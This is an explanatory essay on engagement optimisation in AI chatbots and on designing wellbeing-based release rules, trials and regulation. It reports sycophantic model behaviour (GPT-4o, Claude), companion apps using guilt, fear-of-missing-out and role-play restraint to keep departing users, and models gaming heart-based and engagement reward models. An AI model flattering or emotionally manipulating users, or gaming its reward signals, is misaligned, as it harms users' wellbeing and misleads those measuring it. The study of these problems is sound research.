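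An appendix compares the most profitable policy with the one that maximises social welfare. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues conclude that the two can differ only when the company is already close to indifferent between showing advertising and leaving it out. This sounds as though revenue and welfare mostly favour the same design, but the proof covers less than that. It guarantees agreement when

long-run revenue gap > 2U + ε × 2β / (1 − β)

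The revenue gap is how much more the company earns, in the long run, from the better of its two options. U is the most that a single answer can matter to the user, β is the weight the company gives to the next period relative to this one, and ε is at least as large as U. With β = 0.95, as in the simulations, the right-hand side is at least 2U + 38U, or 40U. The proof therefore guarantees agreement only if the revenue gap is more than forty times the most that a single answer can matter to the user, though the two policies may well agree in many other cases. Welfare in this model also includes the company's own earnings, so when those are large enough, they dominate both sides of the comparison.

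The result also depends on the assumption that people are more likely to use an answer the more it is worth to them, which leaves out impulsive use. In the main version of the model, subscribers never leave, although the researchers show that most of their reasoning holds without this assumption. The most important assumption is that a design users dislike drives them away. That is reasonable for advertising, but Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic AI was the most popular version even though it left users less satisfied with their social lives. A company that chose designs by their retention would keep that version, and competition would make it harder to give up.

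## How companies have measured and optimised engagement

Chai Research runs a companion app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. It chose its designs by user retention and published its method. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes tests run when the app had millions of daily users. The chatbots are long out of date, but Meta's papers from 2025 and 2026 follow much the same steps.

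### From thirty days to the next message

Chai Research wanted its chatbots to be entertaining. It couldn't observe that directly, so its main metric, which it calls its "north star metric" on its blog, was day-30 retention. This is the share of new users who send at least one message on the thirtieth day after joining. Measuring it takes a month, and everyone in the test has to keep the same chatbot throughout, even a bad one. For most decisions, the company therefore used mean conversation length, which it could usually measure within twelve hours.

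Training required an even quicker measure, because a model needs feedback on single replies. Irvine and colleagues based theirs on what users did next. At first they counted a reply as engaging if the user sent another message, and in later versions if the user sent at least two. They also labelled a reply as bad if the user regenerated it. Users of the app received about 70 million replies a day, regenerated about 14 million and ended about 6 million conversations, which provided feedback without anyone being paid to judge replies. Users gave only about 700,000 star ratings.

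The team trained a small reward model to predict these labels. The chatbot then drafted four replies to each message and sent the one with the highest score.

| Measure | When it is available | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Day-30 retention | After a month | Why people come back |
| Mean conversation length | After about 12 hours | Whether they come back |
| Whether the user sends two more messages | Usually within minutes | How the rest of the conversation goes |
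| The reward model's score | Before the user sees the reply | What the user actually does |

According to the paper's abstract, the method raised conversation length by up to 70%, "which translates to" a rise of more than 30% in retention. The two figures come from different tests. Irvine and colleagues measured retention when they compared three reward models over thirty days, each with its own group of new users. These are the changes relative to a chatbot without a reward model:

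| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

All three reward models lengthened conversations and improved retention, but the one that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. The one that barely lengthened them improved retention twice as much. Anyone who ran only the twelve-hour test of conversation length would therefore have picked the model that did worst on retention, the company's chief metric. The paper's comparisons of larger reward models still rely on length. Length also changes for reasons unrelated to what the chatbot says. When the team added a one-second delay before each reply, conversations became 3% shorter.

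The retention figures are relative too. If 10 in 100 new users would have stayed for a month anyway, a 30% rise means 13 stayed.

Conversation lengths on the app had a very heavy tail. Half of the conversations had ten messages or fewer, while one in a thousand had more than 5,000. The average of such numbers doesn't stabilise as more conversations are added, so Irvine and colleagues redefined mean conversation length to cover only conversations of up to 100 messages. That is a reasonable statistical fix, but it excludes the people a wellbeing team would most want to know about, such as somebody 3,000 messages into a conversation, who may be enjoying a long story or may have stopped sleeping.

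### Hearts and characters at Meta

Meta chose the heart emoji, which users can attach to a reply, as a proxy for long-term satisfaction with its Meta AI assistant. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, picked it partly because it correlated with retention. Users whose share of hearted replies on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. That correlation doesn't show that a model that receives more hearts will retain more users.

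Researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies users would give a heart. They then trained versions of a chatbot with rewards for helpfulness and safety, giving the predicted hearts no weight, a little weight or more weight. With the most weight, hearts rose by 28% in a live test, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies, while the helpfulness score fell by 16%. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so the chatbot also learned to raise its reward by saying goodbye. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in one conversation the chatbot repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

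Optimising for a proxy can evidently make a chatbot end conversations too early, as well as drag them out. Han and colleagues report that hearts increased, but not whether retention, one reason for choosing hearts, also increased.

Meta made engagement the goal for the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". Meta measured breadth, which is how regularly users engaged over a week, and depth, which is how much users engaged if they engaged at all. Meta tested eight versions on randomly chosen users after the public launch in July 2024. Seven raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

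Depth can rise simply because light users leave, which raises the average among those who remain. Breadth includes everyone, and it also rose in the successful tests, so departures probably don't explain the gains in depth.

The failure was version 12, which got most of its training reward from a model that predicted which reply human annotators would find more engaging. On prompts from real users, this reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65%. But when users tried the new version, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. It also used far more emojis. Nie and colleagues now treat a predicted win rate above 65% as a warning that a version has learned to get high scores from the reward model instead of pleasing people.

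That precaution is sensible, and it works because Meta could compare the prediction with actual engagement a week later. The paper names wellbeing as one purpose of the conversations but describes no similar comparison between engagement and wellbeing. The team tracked safety, refusals, preachy tone and whether characters stayed in role, which are all qualities of the replies.

### Forecasting a week from six hours

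Waiting a week for results is still slow when a company has more versions than it can test. In a September 2026 Meta paper, *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues tried to forecast the result of a live test before any user saw the new version.

A classifier trained on past conversations with a Meta assistant estimates how likely a user is to start another session within six hours, given a conversation and the assistant's reply. The current model and the new one answer the same 4,832 prompts, and the classifier scores both sets of replies. A formula fitted to earlier experiments then turns the difference in scores into a forecast of the change in engagement. The formula also uses three other pieces of information, including whether the new model belongs to a higher or lower capability tier than the old one.

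Li and colleagues compared such forecasts with seven-day results in 489 comparisons from 27 live experiments. The most important test covers the latest 113 comparisons, from eight experiments that ran after they had fixed the formula. The method predicted a definite rise or fall in 75 of them. Engagement clearly rose or fell in 68, and 58 of the predictions were right:

precision = 58 / 75 = 77.3%

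recall = 58 / 68 = 85.3%

F1 = 2 × 58 / (75 + 68) = 81.1%

Precision is the share of definite predictions that were right, recall is the share of real changes that the method detected, and F1 combines the two. The method never predicted a rise where engagement clearly fell, or a fall where it clearly rose.

Without the formula, the classifier scored much worse. Its F1 was 34.3%, and it predicted the wrong direction in 31 comparisons, all between models of different tiers. When comparing models of different tiers, it nearly always favoured the one that had lower engagement over the week. The formula corrected this mainly by taking the tier into account. A prediction about the next six hours can therefore give the wrong direction for the next seven days, even when both concern the same kind of behaviour.

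Meta mostly uses the method to choose between training snapshots of one model or between sets of instructions, so the two candidates usually belong to the same tier. On same-tier comparisons, the method's F1 was 66.7%, against 63.0% for the classifier alone, and the difference could be due to chance. The headline figure of 81.1% therefore probably overstates the method's usefulness for everyday decisions.

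Li and colleagues write that "the optimization target is not user welfare" and point out that people may come back because the assistant was useful or because it wasn't. They advise using the score to decide which versions to test live, "never as a launch criterion or a welfare measure".

The advice is good, but it gives users only limited protection. Launch decisions rest on human review and live experiments, and the experiments Li and colleagues describe also measure engagement. A version that answered people's questions so well that they didn't need to return that day could score badly in screening and never reach a live experiment. Li and colleagues acknowledge that screening could discard versions that would have helped users, and recommend that a person review low-scoring versions before anyone rejects them.

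### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o came from training on users' approval rather than the time they spent using it. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

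The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including changes to memory and fresher data. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't say how much each change contributed.

| Check before release | What it found |
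|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good results |
| Live test with a small number of users | They seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| A specific test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

OpenAI went with the numbers despite its testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The live test was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings should get them whether or not it is better for people. Hands-on testing was the only check in the table that pointed to a problem, and it was also the hardest to quantify.

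In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the withdrawal, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In the fuller account a few days later, it said problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even when live tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, take hands-on testing more seriously and let volunteers try some updates early.

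In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that "less time in the product" is often a sign of success. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. If OpenAI keeps to these priorities, its teams have less reason to prolong conversations.

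OpenAI says in the same post that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. This is retention, the measure at the top of Chai's list, and by this measure a lonely user's nightly visits count as a success. "Having done what you came for" is a better goal, but while it is easy to apply to someone who wants to understand a lab result, it is much harder to apply to someone who came because he was lonely. OpenAI doesn't explain in the post how it would measure this.

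### What companions reply when users say goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it, especially after a long conversation. The goodbye gives a company that wants longer sessions a clear signal that the user is about to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six companion apps respond to it. They used GPT-4o to simulate a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app and judged whether each one used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving.

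| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The often-quoted average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, the wellbeing app whose maker De Freitas advises. Including Flourish lowers the average to 31.2%. The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics, whose shares add up to more than 100%, apparently because some replies used more than one tactic.

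| Tactic | Example or description | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% |
| Pressure to respond | Demanding an answer before the user goes | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% |
| Restraint | Grabbing the user's arm in role-play | 13.4% |
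| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on as if nothing had happened | 3.2% |

The audit can't show that training for engagement taught the companions to use these tactics. Chai, which had published its work on maximising retention, had the lowest rate of the five apps that used them. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters picked at random, and a character may grab someone's arm because it was written as a jealous boyfriend. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics come from training, the companies' instructions or something else, and whether the designers know about them. The audit does show that a companion can let users leave without such tactics, since Flourish used none.

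Experiments showed that the tactics work. In one, 1,161 adults chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The researchers randomly assigned the companion's reply, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages (average) | Further time (average) | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
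|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

De Freitas and colleagues describe the largest effect as up to 14 times as much engagement. The ratio is so large because hardly anyone kept writing after a neutral goodbye, and the difference in time was only about 80 seconds. A delay that short won't hurt most people, but an app could repeat the tactic every night.

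The reasons people stayed are more worrying than how long they stayed. The promise of one more thing made them curious, while the other tactics drew replies partly by making them angry. People didn't report staying because they expected to enjoy it. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. In one, a person asked a companion that had described grabbing their arm, "Are you threatening me?" In about three-quarters of the conversations, the person said again that they wanted to leave, and many were polite about it.

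Chai's simplest label marked a companion's reply as engaging if the user answered it. Meta tried a similar signal for its characters, whether the user continued within ten minutes, and used it to help select training examples. A reward model trained on such labels cannot distinguish a delighted user from one who is replying to try to end the conversation, unless other signals separate them.

Users' annoyance probably discourages companies from using the cruder of these tactics. But the most effective tactic, the promise of one more thing, made people no more inclined to quit than a neutral reply did. A company that tested all five tactics and tracked both session length and cancellations would probably keep that one.

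### The harm that nobody measured

These papers and posts are good evidence that large companies have trained or selected chatbots by how much people use or like them. They are weaker evidence about the industry as a whole, because they come from the few companies that chose to publish, and those companies may have changed their practices since. They also can't show that any user was worse off as a result. Chai's users came for stories and role-play, and someone who stays longer for a better story may only be giving up time they would have spent watching television. The farewell experiments lasted minutes, and De Freitas and colleagues leave effects on teenagers and longer-term effects on wellbeing to future research.

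The companies could have learned more about their users' wellbeing at little extra cost, because they were already running randomised experiments. Chai's retention test had at least 10,000 new users in each group and lasted a month. By a standard power calculation, a loneliness questionnaire on day 30 could have detected a difference of about 0.04 SD if everyone had answered it. If only one in ten had answered, it could still have detected a difference of about 0.13 SD, roughly the size of the effects in the experiment that took AI away from ChatGPT users for two weeks. The questionnaire would also have had to reach people who had deleted the app.

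## Setting a wellbeing target for a product

Chai Research would have learned something about its users from a loneliness questionnaire on day 30, but it would still have had to decide what to do with the answers. If a new version keeps more users but leaves them slightly lonelier, somebody will argue that the difference is small or has another cause, and the company will probably release the version. A team can settle that argument before it sees any data by writing a release rule that lists which results would allow a release and which would prevent one.

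### The outcome, the date and the comparison

A team should pick one primary outcome. If it tests 20 outcomes that haven't changed, on average one will still look significant at the usual 5% level, and the team is likely to publicize that one. The outcome should come from the product's goal, not from whatever data the logs contain. Life satisfaction is a reasonable choice for a companion meant to make people happier, and for a tutor the outcome should be how well users do on a test without the AI.

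The target should set a measurement date late enough for the product's novelty to wear off. In the trials of companions, the improvement in mood after a chat often faded within a month, so measuring at three months is safer. For a tutor, students should take the test some weeks after they last used the product.

The right comparison group depends on the claim. A team can judge an update by comparing the new version with the current one, but to claim that the product is good for people, it needs a comparison group without the product, preferably one given something else pleasant to do. Few updates will raise life satisfaction measurably, so a sensible team would require routine updates to do no harm and an occasional larger trial to show that the product does some good.

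The team must also decide the smallest change that matters, which no formula can determine. If the SD on the Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS) is 6, a gain of 0.1 SD is 0.6 points on a scale from 5 to 35. That gain may be worthwhile for a free app that takes ten minutes a day, but not for one that takes two hours. The team should set this threshold before seeing the results, because afterwards almost any gain will look large enough.

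### How many people a test needs

The earlier formula for an 80% chance of detecting an effect, here written as d standard deviations, simplifies to

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Detecting an effect of 0.2 SD takes 392 people in each group, and halving the effect to 0.1 SD quadruples that to about 1,570.

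The study needs 1,570 people per group to answer the final survey. If only 60% of those enrolled do, the team must enrol about 2,600 per group. Asking everyone the same questions at the start reduces the number needed, because the analysis can then account for differences that were already there. If starting and final scores correlate at 0.7, the number falls by about half (1 − 0.7² = 0.51).

A guardrail is a measure that must not get worse, such as dependence, time with other people or unaided skill. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify uses guardrails when deciding whether to release a change. Its main conditions are that at least one success measure is significantly better and every guardrail is significantly "non-inferior", meaning the data rule out a decline larger than a margin fixed in advance.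 Spotify also stops a release if any measure is significantly worse, or if the experiment fails a quality check, for instance because the groups aren't the planned sizes. A wellbeing team should also check that both groups answered the final survey at similar rates.

Every guardrail gives a good version another chance to fail by bad luck. With one primary outcome and three guardrails, each with 80% power and all independent, a version that helps as much as hoped and harms nothing passes only 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues prove that dividing the accepted 20% risk of a miss among the four tests restores the overall 80%. Each test then needs 95% power, which replaces 0.84 with 1.64:

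people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 1.64)² / d² ≈ 26 / d²

That is about two-thirds more people than before. Further guardrails require surprisingly few additional people. MIT Media Lab's *Towards Open Benchmarks for Human Flourishing with AI* presents 26 categories of risk that experts drew up at a workshop, and a guardrail for each would raise the number only to about 39 / d². The number of questions users are willing to answer would limit the guardrails long before the number of available users did.

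### Why "no significant harm" is a bad guardrail

Many companies use a simpler test and release a change if its confidence interval includes zero. Alcain, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Neutral Is Not Free*, a paper from Meta, explain why this is backwards. The less data a team collects, the wider the interval and the easier it is to pass. They propose calculating the expected loss instead, which is the chance that the change does harm multiplied by the average size of the harm if it does. For an estimated effect m with standard error s, where negative values of m are harmful:

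expected loss = s × φ(m/s) − m × Φ(−m/s)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the share of it to the left of a point. Suppose two updates affect how much time users spend with other people:

| | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval | Includes zero? | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update A | −0.10 SD | 0.06 | −0.22 to +0.02 | Yes, so release | 0.10 SD |
| Update B | −0.03 SD | 0.01 | −0.05 to −0.01 | No, so block | 0.03 SD |

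Under the usual rule, the company releases the update with three times the expected harm. Alcain and colleagues set two thresholds for the expected decline. The company blocks a change above the higher threshold, and people review a change that falls between the two. On 17 past experiments, a threshold of a 1% expected decline reproduced all of an expert committee's decisions. The committee had blocked only three of the changes, and the method caught two of those when the researchers tested each experiment with a threshold fitted to the other 16. They designed the method for technical changes such as software migrations, so its use for wellbeing is untested, although the calculation is the same.

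A team that keeps revising a change until it passes may succeed by luck. Small losses can also add up across updates that pass fairly. If each monthly update reduces time with other people by 0.03 SD, each falls within a margin of 0.1 SD, but the total loss after a year is 0.36 SD. A team can detect this by keeping a small random group of users on last year's version and comparing everyone else with them.

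### A plan for a companion and a plan for a tutor

The margins and ceilings in these two plans are illustrations, and a team would have to defend its own.

| | Companion | Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Life satisfaction (SWLS) | Score on a test without AI |
| Date | Three months after joining | Four weeks after the last lesson with the tutor |
| Comparison group | New sign-ups who get a journaling app first and the companion later | Classes that have the same lessons with a textbook |
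| Smallest change that matters | 0.1 SD | 0.2 SD |
| Guardrails | Time with other people, handling a quarrel without AI, dependence | Gap between confidence and skill, persistence on a hard problem |
| Reported separately | People who were severely lonely at the start | Students who started in the bottom third |
| Needed per group | 2,600 people | About 2,750 students in 110 classes |

The companion passes if all of these hold:

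- The 95% interval for its effect on life satisfaction lies above zero.
- The interval for time with other people lies above −0.1 SD. Two weeks without AI raised in-person contact by 0.18 SD among ChatGPT users, so a margin of 0.1 should catch a loss of that size.
- The interval for unaided skill also lies above −0.1 SD. Participants write a reply to an angry friend without the AI, and graders score it without knowing who had the companion.
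- No more than 3% of its users score above 3 on the five-point dependence scale, and the interval's upper end must be below that ceiling. An average would hide the few people who matter here, and any companion that people like will produce more attachment than a journaling app.

The team needs to recruit severely lonely people separately. Fang, who worked on the MIT and OpenAI trial, told AI Frontiers that a follow-up could screen for people with severe loneliness or depression. If severely lonely people make up a tenth of users, a group of 2,600 contains only 260 of them, enough to detect an effect of about 0.25 SD. The team could recruit more until each group has 400 of them, then apply the expected-loss rule, reviewing the release if the expected loss exceeds 0.05 SD and blocking it if the loss exceeds 0.10 SD. An estimated effect of zero would pass, −0.05 SD would lead to a review, and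 −0.10 SD would block the release. The team should also publish how many people's scores fell by at least 7 points, about the smallest drop that measurement noise alone would seldom produce.

The tutor needs so many students because whole classes use it together, and classmates resemble each other. If 15% of the variation in scores lies between classes of 25, the number needed is larger by a factor of

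1 + (25 − 1) × 0.15 = 4.6

With two guardrails, detecting an effect of 0.2 SD would take about 600 students per group if they were all independent. Students in the same class aren't, which raises the number to about 2,750. Google's trial in Sierra Leone had only 48 classrooms, which helps explain its wide confidence interval. Good data on earlier marks could cut the number of students needed by half or more. Reporting results for weaker students separately matters because the benefit in Sierra Leone went mostly to stronger students.

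### One score or a floor for each goal

Some teams would rather combine everything into one number, which product managers call an overall evaluation criterion. Suppose a team gives life satisfaction a weight of 0.7 and time with other people a weight of 0.3, and a new version raises the first by 0.10 SD and lowers the second by 0.15 SD:

0.7 × 0.10 − 0.3 × 0.15 = +0.025

The version passes, although it would fail the companion's rule above. A single score always allows a gain on one component to offset a loss on another. Training makes this worse, because it will raise whichever component is easiest to raise and let the others fall.

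With separate floors, a gain on one measure can't make up for falling below the floor on another. A version that raised life satisfaction by 0.5 SD and reduced time with other people by 0.15 SD would fail, though many users might reasonably prefer it. Choosing the margins also requires value judgements. Alcain and colleagues suggest judging a change by its worst measure where a standard is non-negotiable, and by a weighted sum where a board can agree on how to weigh one loss against another. For a companion, the practical approach is to use floors for harms and a combined score only to choose among the versions that pass. A team that thinks a floor is too strict can change it, but only in writing and only for the next release.

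### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

Three months is a long time in this industry, and a year is longer. A surrogate index estimates a late effect from several early ones. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, use older data to work out how well a set of early measures predicts the late outcome, then apply those weights to the early results of a new experiment. In the simplest case:

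predicted late effect = sum of (weight × early effect)

Suppose older data show that life satisfaction after a year rises by 0.3 SD for each SD of mood at four weeks and by 0.2 for each SD of time with friends, and falls by 0.2 for each SD of dependence. A new version raises mood, lowers time with friends and raises dependence, each by 0.1 SD:

0.3 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = −0.01 SD

A team that looked only at mood would have celebrated. The prediction depends on three assumptions:

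- **Unconfoundedness.** Nothing but chance, or measured differences between people, decided who got the new version. Random assignment takes care of this.
- **Surrogacy.** The version affects the late outcome only through the early measures. This fails if it also keeps people up at night and nobody asked about sleep.
- **Comparability.** The early measures predict the late outcome in the new experiment as they did in the older data. This could fail if the older data came from a companion that people used for homework.

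Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. Six quarters of employment data were enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from waiting for the full nine years of data. But they could check this only because they had the full nine years of data. When the treatment and the late outcome appear in separate datasets, researchers can't use the data to test whether surrogacy holds.

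Online companies have had some success with similar methods. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from a surrogate index, based on 14 days of data, with results after 63 days in 200 Netflix experiments. The two agreed about 95% of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds because most of the changes had no significant effect. Of the changes that would have been launched based on the index, 79% also passed on the 63-day data, and these made up 65% of all the changes that passed on that data. None of the changes selected using the index turned out to be significantly harmful. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that predictions of 18-month revenue became accurate after the first month, whereas a policy based directly on early revenue did not detectably beat the status quo.

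*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most thought that short-run gains rarely become long-run losses. The exceptions included changes to content quality, which are similar to the changes a companion team makes. When Facebook removed some quality controls for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. One expert also described how a short-run measure can stop predicting a long-run outcome once a team tries to raise it. For example, activity on day 7 might predict activity on day 60 until the team sends everyone a notification on day 7.

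All these companies were predicting use or revenue, and Meta's score for whether someone will return within six hours is a surrogate of the same kind. None of this evidence shows that four weeks of questionnaires predict a year of wellbeing. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a long experiment, and that learning an index from experiments alone takes at least as many long experiments as the index has components. Netflix had 123 past experiments on which to test new launch rules (*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, 2025). A wellbeing team has no such archive, so it should keep its first few trials running for a year, even after the release decision.

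### A wellbeing mode that users choose

Anderson and colleagues propose a wellbeing mode in their position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The aim is to build a good version of a product, which a release rule can't do because it only stops bad ones. Users would opt in, and the ordinary assistant could stay as it is for coding or summaries.

Users would also choose a role for the AI. A concierge does what they ask, a collaborator thinks with them, and a coach challenges them. If the divorced man asked for help declining a card game, a concierge would write the message. A coach might first ask whether he wants to miss another game, since he had said he wanted to keep those friends, and would write the message if he still wanted to decline.

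Success would depend on delayed outcomes such as less regret and progress towards the user's own goals. In this mode, the AI would check for patterns across conversations, such as repeated requests for reassurance or lost sleep. It could then slow down, point out the pattern and ask whether the user wants it to take a different role. Anderson and colleagues also want limits on harm to other people, because an AI that pleases one side of a quarrel can hurt the other. Providers would publish what each mode is optimised for.

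They answer the charge of paternalism by saying that users choose the mode and can overrule it. That answer works well for a coach, whom people hire to be told unwelcome things. It works less well for another of their comparisons, a parent refusing a child sweets, because the child never agreed to it. They also call for audits of the defaults and labels that could still steer users. This is unlikely to settle the disagreement. Participants at a Stanford workshop co-organised with Anthropic split over where protecting adults becomes paternalism, according to *AI Companions* (2026).

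Privacy is a harder objection, because checking for regret means asking people about their lives weeks later. Anderson and colleagues reply that follow-ups should be voluntary and minimal. They add that companies already train on engagement, which also shapes people's lives, and that nobody audits this training.

An opt-in coaching mode is hard to evaluate because people who choose it are probably more willing to change than people who don't, so comparing the two groups would overstate its benefit. Randomly offering the mode to some users avoids this bias but requires a large trial. If one in five accepts and benefits by 0.2 SD, the average gain among everyone offered it is only 0.04 SD, and the trial needs 9,800 people per group. If people sign up first and a randomly chosen half have to wait, the trial needs only 392 per group. The result would apply only to people who want a coach, but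 they are the people who would use the mode.

### How Anthropic trained Claude to flatter less

Anthropic has already measured sycophancy in Claude and trained against it, as *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes. The company started with a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. A classifier found roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A second classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly.

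Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations. The rate was 38% for conversations about spirituality and 25% for those about relationships, and Anthropic chose to work on relationships because that topic produced the most cases of sycophancy overall. Some users wanted Claude to agree that their partner was wrong, and others wanted help reading romance into ordinary friendliness. Users also argued back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% on other topics. When users argued back, Claude's rate of sycophancy rose from 9% to 18%.

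Anthropic turned the ways people push back into invented scenarios. For each scenario, Claude wrote two replies, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed the company's constitution. To test the resulting models, Anthropic used real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. It gave the new model the first part of each conversation as though the new model had written the earlier replies. This is a hard test because models tend to stay consistent with what they appear to have already said. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and it improved in other areas too.

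The choice of target is the best part of this work, because the team looked for where its product failed real users and trained on that. The evidence that the training worked is weaker. Many things changed between the two models, so Anthropic doesn't credit the new data with the whole improvement. It also used Claude to grade replies both in training and in measuring sycophancy, and related graders may share blind spots. In the EUDAIMONIA benchmark's longer conversations, which outsiders designed, Opus 4.7 still flattered users more than its results on opening messages had suggested. Nobody knows what users did after receiving guidance, though Anthropic suggests interviewing people afterwards to begin finding out.

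### Measures to keep out of training

A product trained on a wellbeing score would almost certainly learn to game it to some degree. A companion could raise the divorced man's SWLS score by persuading him that nobody his age has many friends, or by talking about gratitude just before the survey arrives. If the survey reached only users who stayed, the companion could also raise the average by boring the least satisfied users until they left. This could happen without any engineer intending it, because training reinforces whatever raises the score.

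Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal, each needing more resources than the last. The first scores single replies for behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider someone else's perspective. It is easy to fake, because a model can add "How might she see it?" to every reply. The second uses another model to predict how a conversation will turn out. The third compares whole conversations by what users later say about them, for instance whether they regret a decision. This comes closest to the goal, but users' answers can still be polite or mistaken.

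Better signals reduce gaming but don't eliminate it, so a team should use different measures for training, release decisions, and audits. It could train on scores for replies, decide releases with questionnaires, and audit with measures such as friends' reports or a new unaided test each year. The people who train the model shouldn't see the audit measures. If the training score rises by 0.3 SD while the audit measures stay flat, the model has probably learned to raise the score without improving users' wellbeing.

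Using a measure to choose between versions also makes the winner's score less trustworthy, even if nobody trains on the measure. Suppose 20 versions are equally good and the standard error of each estimate is 0.05 SD. The top scorer will appear about 0.09 SD better than average by luck. The team should test the winner again on new users before relying on its score.

Holding back the best measures for audits means training the model on worse ones. A team can move an audit measure into training once it has found a replacement, but it can't use the same measure both to train the model and to prove that the model is good for people.

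### What the rules already require

California has the most specific rules among those discussed here. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. It exempts some narrow products, such as customer-service bots, but its definition could include a general-purpose assistant. Operators must:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI, if a reasonable person could be misled
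- maintain and publish a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, including referrals to crisis services
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours of continuing use, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human
- from 1 July 2027, report each year on their protocols and on how many crisis referrals they made

People harmed by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Operators must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* points out that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable.

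The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. It rises when more users are in distress, but also when the company gains users or improves its detection, and an operator could lower it by detecting less. An earlier draft, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, would have required regular third-party audits and data on how often suicidal thoughts came up. The final law requires neither, and it doesn't require anyone to measure loneliness, dependence or time with other people. Operators would also never have to show the three-hour reminder to a teenager who chats for two hours every night.

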